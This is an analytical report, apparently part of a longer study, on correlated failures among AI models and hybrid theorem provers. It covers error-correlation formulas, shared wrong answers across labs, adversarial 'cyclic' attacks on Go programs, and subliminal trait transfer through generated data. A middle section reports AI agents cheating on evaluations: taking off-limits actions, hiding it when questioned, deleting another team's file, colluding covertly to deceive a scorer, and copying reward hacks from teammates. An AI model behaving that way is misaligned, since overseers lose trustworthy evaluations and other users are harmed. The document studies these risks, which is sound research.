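Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. A case now has chance a of defeating system A and chance b of defeating system B, and

P(both fail) = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than two independent systems would. Both formulas assume that on any given case, one system's failure doesn't affect the other's.

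Suppose hybrids A and B each fail half the time on some tenth of all cases and never on the rest, so each fails 5% of the time overall. How often they fail together depends on how much their hard cases overlap.

| Cases that are hard for B | Both fail | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones as for A | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| A random tenth, unrelated to A's | 0.25% | 0 |
| Only cases that are easy for A | 0% | −0.05 |

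The correlation r is the covariance of the two systems' failures divided by p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate of each system. The probability that both fail is p² + r·p(1 − p). When p = 0.05, this is 0.0025 + 0.0475r, so B is less useful as a backup when r is higher.

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of A's failures that B covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 57% |
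| 0.7 | 3.6% | 29% |

Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation can capture how systems fail together, and the example of A and B supports their doubt. If the same cases are hard for both systems and the share of hard cases rises from a tenth to half, the systems fail together 12.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, yet the correlation between their failures falls from 0.47 to 0.33. A correlation measured on one set of questions therefore may not hold for another.

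Extra versions can make a system much more reliable even when their failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. The versions clearly did not fail independently, but groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups did worse than some single versions.

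### What a group of systems is worth

A related formula converts a group of correlated systems into an equivalent number of independent ones. If N systems have equally variable errors with an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of one system. For independent systems it would be 1/N. The group is therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent systems. Ten systems are worth 5.3 at a correlation of 0.1, 2.2 at 0.4 and 1.4 at 0.7. Adding more systems can never raise the figure above 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.7 even a thousand systems are worth less than 1.5.

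The effective number is most useful when people average the systems' answers or put them to a vote. Hybrids with a reliable checker don't need a vote, because one valid proof is enough even if every other attempt fails. Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in industrial plants, where either of two separate safety channels can order a shutdown. For a pair like this, the chance that both fail matters more than the effective number.

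### How often language models make the same errors

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation used in the joint-failure formula. They compared which questions each model got wrong. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test focused on common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer.

In the main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on the answers in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. Markets with 40 copies did about as well as markets with 5.

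Begin and colleagues also compared small models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. If two systems each failed 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.40 would mean that the second succeeded on more than half of the cases where the first failed. Using a different family therefore helped considerably, but the models were still far from independent. The researchers acknowledge that TruthfulQA may exaggerate the correlation, since models may learn the same misconceptions in pretraining.

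They also found that preference optimisation, a late stage of assistant training that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer, makes copies of a model more alike. In one open model family, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-weight version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-weight version. This suggests that repeated attempts by a heavily trained assistant will vary less. It doesn't show that the same training makes different companies' models more alike, because the researchers compared each model only with itself at each stage.

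*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest error correlations between models from different companies. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like one forecaster with some random noise.

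That conclusion is too strong, because of how Spiro calculated the errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast by picking random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and half of the answers turn out to be yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

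0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

Two people who have nothing in common would thus get nearly the same correlation as the three models. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, for whom an earlier study found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the contrast is informative only if that study calculated errors in the same way. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. The models are several generations old.

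### Different companies, same wrong answers

In the broadest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
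| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Whether two models came from the same developer made surprisingly little difference to how often they failed together. After adjusting for accuracy and some other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the Helm collection, and 7 points more often in the Hugging Face collection. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, and in the Helm collection accuracy had a larger effect than company. If this pattern continues, the strongest models, which teams most want to use in hybrids, may also make the most similar errors.

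Models from different companies can also share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related, but separately trained models seem unlikely to match so closely. A team that wants two different components would do better to compare their errors than to rely on their names.

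These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the chance that both fail. Two models could rarely fail on the same question, yet always choose the same wrong answer when they do. A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer to measuring that chance. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had ranked them at random. However, some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some firms used the same model, so not all of the difference comes from errors that different models share.

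### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Agreement on errors may simply mean that some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same two collections. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. In its simplest form,

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(kᵢtⱼ + dᵢ).

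Here tⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and kᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated tⱼ, dᵢ and kᵢ from the data, then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than the formula predicts.

Treating all questions as equally hard left a clear positive correlation between most pairs of models. Letting difficulty vary made the leftover correlation much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs. A study can therefore find a lot of excess agreement or almost none, depending on how much agreement it assumes independent models would show. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of agreement.

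But Jo and colleagues' method can also hide real similarity. If every model in the analysis fails on a question because of the same flaw, the method counts the question as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlation almost disappeared, even though those models probably share much of their design and training. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. In the Hugging Face collection, models also grouped by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity there is real. They can't tell whether the same is true of the Helm collection.

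The cause of a joint failure matters for choosing a remedy, even though the damage is the same for someone relying on both systems. If two hybrids fail on a theorem because it is extremely hard, replacing one company's model with another's won't help much. If they fail because both models learned the same faulty pattern from the web, a component with different training might succeed. A study that includes only language models can't separate these explanations, because it can't show whether a question is hard only for language models or for every kind of system.

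### Do different models misbehave alike?

Cheating and answering a hard question wrongly are different kinds of failure, and two models could be similar in one but not the other. The evidence on cheating is also mixed.

Cheating is common to models from different companies. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, by doing something off limits to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

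Some models cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks in 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a model that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows some of the results.

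| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Models from one company differ almost as much as models from different companies, so a hybrid's tendency to cheat could change a lot when its developers move to a newer version of the same model.

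We can't tell from the models' different cheating rates whether they cheat on the same occasions. Two models that each cheat in 8% of runs might always do so in the same two scenarios out of 25, and so cheat together 8% of the time, or in two entirely different scenarios, and so never cheat together. Two models can't cheat together more often than the lower of their rates, so a pair that includes GPT-6.2 Astra can't both cheat in more than 0.8% of runs on these tasks. Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments in which the scenarios take place, so researchers could estimate the covariance of cheating between models, though 11 environments is a small sample.

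Cheating in the same scenario also doesn't show that models have a common goal. If a scoring program has an obvious loophole, models with quite different dispositions may all use it. Drake and Eberstadt found shared persona directions in versions of one model with the same pretraining, so their finding is not evidence of a common persona across companies.

Coordination would require models to communicate or to predict each other's actions, and neither Gray Swan's nor the institute's cheating rates measure this. However, Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test, exchanging more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. They all came from OpenAI and were taking the same test, so the incident doesn't show that agents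 built on different companies' models would cooperate.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Models with different origins can still come to fail together if they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check that they could pass by cheating, and they could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record.

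When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. That rose to 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On new problems, again with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not.

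Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As a rough calculation, if one agent cheats 2% of the time and its neighbour then copies it 44% of the time, both cheat in about 0.9% of cases. If neither could see the other's work, the figure would be 0.04%.

The joint-failure formulas assume that one system's failure on a given case doesn't affect the other, but this assumption breaks down when the systems interact. Two companies' models could make independent errors when tested separately and highly correlated ones when they work together. Hybrids such as the full version of AlphaProof Nexus face this problem because their agents can imitate each other's faulty drafts, even though Lean would not accept those drafts as proofs. A team that wants a second hybrid as a backup should keep the two from seeing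 each other's unfinished work, even though sharing it might help them solve more problems.

### From models to hybrids

None of these studies tested a hybrid, so applying their results to two hybrids built on different foundation models requires several assumptions that the studies did not check.

One assumption is that models that make the same errors on general questions also get stuck on the same proofs. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice questions, forecasts and common misconceptions, where models can learn the same wrong answer from the same web pages. A model that gets stuck on a proof has usually failed to think of a step, and fewer web pages would teach it a particular wrong idea, so failures on proofs could be less correlated than errors on general questions. They could also be more correlated, if all the models learned the same standard methods from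 the same textbooks.

Search makes it even harder to predict how hybrids fail from how single answers fail. Suppose two models can each never solve 10% of problems and have a 10% chance per attempt of solving any other problem. In the best case, the problems they can never solve don't overlap, and in the worst case they are the same. The table shows how often both models fail.

| Blind spots | One attempt each | 100 attempts each |
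|---|---|---|
| The same problems | 82.9% | 10% |
| Different problems | 82.8% | Almost 0% |

With one attempt each, most failures are due to chance, so the correlation between the models' failures is almost the same whether or not they have the same blind spots. After 100 attempts, chance hardly matters and the remaining failures come from blind spots. The correlation is then close to 1 if the models have the same blind spots and slightly negative if they don't. Real models are less extreme, but hybrids such as AlphaProof Nexus make many attempts at each problem. Two hybrids may therefore fail on the same problems even if the correlation between their single answers is low, and may solve problems the other misses even if it is moderate.

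*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar problem in ordinary software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. More search, like more debugging, removes the failures that are easiest to remove, and both systems may share those that remain.

The checker also changes which errors matter. Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer, but Lean would reject a wrong proof no matter how many models proposed it. Shared errors still matter in the parts of a hybrid that Lean doesn't check. If two companies' models make the same mistake when translating a problem into Lean, comparing their translations won't reveal it.

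Ranking unfinished drafts is another such part. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judges another's answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when they match its own. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. In AlphaProof Nexus, one Gemini model ranks drafts written by another, so a judge from a different company might catch some faults that Gemini misses, but probably not all.

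Two hybrids can also fail together because they share a symbolic part or the same limits in their notation. If that causes failure in 4% of cases, both hybrids fail in at least those 4%, however different their components are. In geometry, for example, AlphaGeometry 2 failed on eight of the 50 olympiad problems and InternGeometry failed on six of those eight. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about one problem in common. The correlation is about 0.85, but AlphaGeometry 2's notation can't express any of the six problems, so its network can't have caused those failures. If we measured only how often hybrids fail together, we would wrongly attribute such failures to their components.

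Training may also make components more or less alike. If two teams fine-tune different foundation models on the same proofs, the models might start proposing the same steps. AlphaGeometry 2's networks still proposed slightly different points after training on the same geometry, but that difference is too little evidence to predict what would happen with two general models.

Nobody knows whether a model that often cheats on agent tasks would also cheat when writing proofs. The tasks in Gray Swan's scenarios have loopholes, and Lean has far fewer. A model prone to cheating may have little opportunity to do so in a hybrid that uses Lean, but more in one such as AlphaEvolve, whose users write their own scoring programs.

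Researchers could test most of this with the basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus. They could put models from three companies into its loop with Lean and give each model 100 attempts at each of several hundred theorems of varying difficulty, with no access to the other models' drafts. Each model's share of successful attempts on each theorem would give the values needed for the covariance formula. They should also run a second batch of 100 attempts per theorem with each model, to find out how often two batches from the same model fail together. If Gemini and Claude failed together as often as two batches of Gemini did, adding Claude would help no more than giving Gemini more attempts. Researchers would also need to check the theorems that no model proved, since a gap in Lean's library or a faulty formal statement might be the cause.

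## Do networks trained from scratch fail independently?

Two foundation models can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same web pages. A network trained from scratch on data generated by a program avoids this cause of shared failure, which is a reason to use it as a backup for a system that relies on a foundation model. The two can still fail together for other reasons. Several groups separately trained Go-playing networks that had the same weakness, and two hybrids that use the same symbolic engine share its gaps. If a language model wrote the training examples, the network can also pick up traits from it that no reader would notice in the examples.

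### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides when their outputs differ. The method relies on the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version was run on a million test cases. Each was extremely reliable, but two or more versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

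*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to mistakes in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. When computing the angles of a triangle whose corners lie almost on one line, for example, one version might fail because it divides by a number close to zero, and another because it picks the wrong one of two possible angles.

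Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent such failures. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had misdescribed their work, which tested only whether failures are statistically independent.

Two networks trained from scratch may well be less diverse than two programs written by different people. Programmers bring different habits and educations to a problem, whereas two networks can have the same architecture, training method and data generator, and differ only in their random starting weights.

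### One weakness in many Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The strongest Go programs work much like a hybrid on step 2 of the scale. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program plays the suggestions out under the exact rules. The network learns from games the Go program plays against itself.

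Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking network from random weights by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat this one opponent. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

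The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which leads KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a loop and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

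This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo running at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Training the attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on very good home hardware.

Wang and colleagues then used the same attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, partly because the attacker's search predicts its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. But the attacker loses to human amateurs, so any wins against superhuman programs need an explanation.

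People transferred the attack to other programs much more successfully. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

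How much protection a second program gives depends on the attacker. Leela Zero would have been an excellent backup for KataGo against the fixed attack, since it won about 94% of those games, but it would have added very little against a person who understood the weakness and could adjust to a new opponent. Tests on ordinary games would not have revealed this weakness, because large loops are rare in normal play.

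Jo and colleagues could not always tell whether language models failed together because of a shared flaw or because the questions were hard. The Go case also avoids this problem. Human players find these positions fairly easy once someone has explained them, so the programs share a flaw.

An amateur would be no help to KataGo in a normal game but could have protected it from this attacker. For cases like this, Dung and Mai recommend a weaker method that fails independently over a stronger one that doesn't.

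### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games against the program at the superhuman setting.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, training new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the results for cyclic attacks.

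| Program | Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Training on positions with loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | A different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

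The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. Even so, an attacker that kept learning always found another version of the loop that worked. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without loops, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

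The new architecture is the most informative test of whether a different kind of network would fail independently. The vulnerable programs had mostly used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large loops. A transformer can compare distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem.

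Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch, using only games that it played against itself. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players when it searched enough positions. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. After further training, an adapted attacker won the 78% of games shown in the table.

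The two kinds of network had no weights or training games in common, so the most likely cause of their shared failure is the way they trained. A program that only plays itself always has an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots, and that opponent may never exploit its misjudgment of a loop. Tseng and colleagues can't rule out that neural networks in general have this limit, or that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would change the training method rather than only the starting weights.

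Wu explains the weakness in similar terms in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", which are empty spaces that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four corner points around it. The rule works for ordinary groups, but when a group forms a loop, its two eyes can look false and still keep it alive. Loops are so rare in KataGo's training games that the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and gets the wrong answer.

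According to Wu, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the research problem unsolved, since there are far too many possible loops to cover. The KataGo project has also released transformer networks, which AI Sensei, a service for analysing Go games, says misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of the cyclic attack on these networks.

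A narrow network can learn a wrong goal as easily as a wrong rule. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, and it learned to go to the end of the level instead. Both goals earned the same reward in training, so the reward would not have steered a second agent with different starting weights toward the coin either. To separate the goals, the researchers would have had to move the coin during training.

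Something similar could affect geometry networks. GenesisGeo tends to fail when a problem needs a construction that was rare in its training data. If two teams train networks from scratch on theorems from the same generator, the same constructions will be rare in both training sets, so the networks may fail on many of the same problems. No one has measured how often this happens.

### Gaps that come with the engine

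The two olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry 2 could express but not solve are the sixth problems of 2018 and 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues name inversion, projective geometry and the radical axis among the techniques missing from its engine.

Inversion shows what is missing. It uses a circle with centre O and radius r, and moves every point P to a point P′ on the same ray from O, such that

OP × OP′ = r².

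Inversion moves points near the centre far away and distant points close to it. A circle through the centre becomes a straight line, so a difficult question about several circles can become an easier one about lines. A person can invert a whole diagram in one step. An engine without the technique has to reach the same conclusion through many smaller steps, and the network has to supply the extra points those steps need.

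Replacing the network does not give the engine the rules it lacks. The full AlphaGeometry 2 already combined networks with different sizes, inputs and starting weights, and it solved neither problem. Training another network on the engine's data would probably not help much, because no proof in that data uses a rule that the engine lacks.

A fault in the engine would also affect every network in the same way. The one known faulty proof from the first AlphaGeometry contains a bad deduction by the engine. If another network had proposed the same points, the engine could have made the same mistake.

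A different symbolic method can cover some of these gaps. Wu's method, named after the mathematician Wu Wenjun and unrelated to KataGo's developer, turns a diagram into polynomial equations and has no list of geometric rules. Chervonyi and colleagues cite results by Sinha and colleagues (2024) on the original 30 olympiad problems:

| System | Solved of 30 |
|---|---|
| First AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
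| The engine and Wu's method | 21 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| First AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

Wu's method solved seven of the 16 problems that the engine missed, and two of the five that the complete AlphaGeometry missed. It uses no neural network and long predates AlphaGeometry. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only 30 problems, but a team that wants a second geometry system should consider changing the engine before training another network.

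### When a language model writes the training data

A network trained from scratch may still learn from text that a language model wrote, and it could copy the model's mistakes. If two teams train new networks on proofs by the same language model, both training sets will also lack any idea that the model never uses. The model then limits both networks much as a shared engine would.

A stranger effect is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. One model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the main experiment with two small open models. It works as follows:

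1. The researchers give a model a preference, for example by telling it that it loves owls. This makes it the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except whole numbers below 1,000 in a fixed format, and keep 30,000 lists.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, which has no special preference, on these lists.
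5. They ask this student about its favourite animal.

Although the lists contained only numbers, the student named the teacher's animal much more often than it had before. For some animals, Llama 3.1 8B did so almost every time.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect occurs with chemical symbols, solutions to school mathematics problems and Python code, not just numbers. They also found that a student often picks up a related trait more strongly than the intended one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of their comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so a test for only the teacher's trait could miss much of the change.

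If a language model wrote Lean proofs as training data, checking the proofs would not remove such a signal. Lean would reject invalid proofs, but the signal could lie in which of many valid proofs the model wrote.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about starting weights. If the original model's weights are w, training the teacher to express a love of owls changes them slightly, to w + d. On any prompt, this shifts the teacher's output by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each part of the output.

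The student starts at w, so its output differs from the teacher's by this same shift. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To see whether s points the same way as d, multiply the two:

s · d = ηdᵀJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, d. If d affects the output at all, the step moves the student towards d, even when the prompt only asks for numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and imitating the same numbers could push its weights in a direction unrelated to owls.

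The argument covers only one small training step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will change enough to acquire the trait. But it fitted the early experiments well. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Hadley and Gultepe add indirect support with an experiment in which they put random noise into a model's weights and used this noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. It should have weakened the effect if the preference travelled through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. This suggests that the preference reaches the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, which an unrelated model would not have. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that teacher and student must start from the same weights, but newer evidence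 shows that this requirement is too strict.

### Weaker transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer occurs between models that don't share starting weights, training text or architecture. They used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, including versions that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the pretraining data.

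For each pair, they fine-tuned the teacher to prefer an animal and trained the student on the teacher's numbers. They also trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. A run counted as positive only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The table shows how common positive runs were and the median increase in probability among them.

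| Teacher and student | Positive runs | Median rise in positive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
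| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column understates the advantage of shared weights because its medians cover different shares of the runs. The median of 35.3 points for the same Pythia model covers nearly all the runs, while the median of 0.8 points for models with different starting weights and data order covers only the most successful 19%.

The transfer is weak but real. With different starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs were positive, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. A few effects were large, with one positive run in 20 raising the probability by at least 9.4 points and the biggest rise reaching 61.1 points. The runs covered many combinations of training settings, so the percentages don't predict how often transfer would occur with a particular team's settings.

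The advantage of shared weights disappeared in another set of experiments, where the student wrote the text itself and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as within one model, with transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name, even when the name never appears in the text. Removing 43 animal words from the calculation greatly reduced the effect. A new component trained this way will probably be less independent of the teacher than one trained only on the teacher's text.

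Tang and colleagues mostly studied very small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it made the student worse at ordinary language. Larger models and more serious traits may behave differently.

### What a blank network could pick up

The students in all these experiments were pretrained language models that already had a concept of an owl, so training on the numbers only had to make that concept more prominent. A network trained from scratch on nothing but lists of numbers has no concept of an owl and no token for the word.

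Tang and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also used students from early stages of pretraining. In the experiments where students matched the teacher's probabilities, a Pythia student that had completed 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with strong preferences. Students from step 4,000 onwards did acquire preferences, so a model seems to need some pretraining before it can pick up a trait in this way. But all the students were fine-tuned only briefly. Nobody has tested a component trained from scratch, which might learn from a language model's examples for its entire training.

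A blank network could certainly learn the pattern in the numbers. Tang and colleagues found that this pattern alone can be enough to pass on the preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at the same rates. In Pythia, these artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists did. In OLMo, they passed on only 5% to 36% as much.

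A table of frequencies carried the preference from one language model to another, even though a table has no persona. A narrow network could presumably do the same. It would learn the teacher's frequencies without favouring owls itself, and its output would repeat them. If a team later fine-tuned a language model on that output, the preference might reappear. This would not make the narrow network dangerous by itself, but passing data through it would not reliably remove such preferences.

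None of this applies to the first AlphaGeometry, because the program that generated its data had no preferences about animals or people. AlphaProof is a mixed case. Its network practised on statements that Gemini had translated, but it did not copy Gemini's reasoning. This probably makes subliminal learning less likely than if it had trained on Gemini's proofs.

### Independent of which systems?

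A component trained from scratch on data generated by a program has one kind of independence, because it does not inherit the dispositions and knowledge that foundation models learn from human text. This independence is weaker if a language model wrote the data, and weaker still if the component learned to match that model's probabilities.

Networks trained from scratch in the same way can still fail on the same cases, as the Go programs show, and so can hybrids that use the same engine. Training from scratch also does not help with cases that are hard for every method. If a team trained three AlphaGeometry-style systems from different random weights, none would have a persona, but all three could easily share a blind spot.

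The published scores can't show how often a network trained from scratch fails on the same ordinary problems as a foundation model. When Chervonyi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini on the 50 olympiad problems, neither solved any. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, but a correlation between its failures and theirs can't be calculated because the other two models failed on every problem. Today's general models are far stronger, so researchers could now compare the two kinds of system, with the same engine for both, on problems that each sometimes solves.
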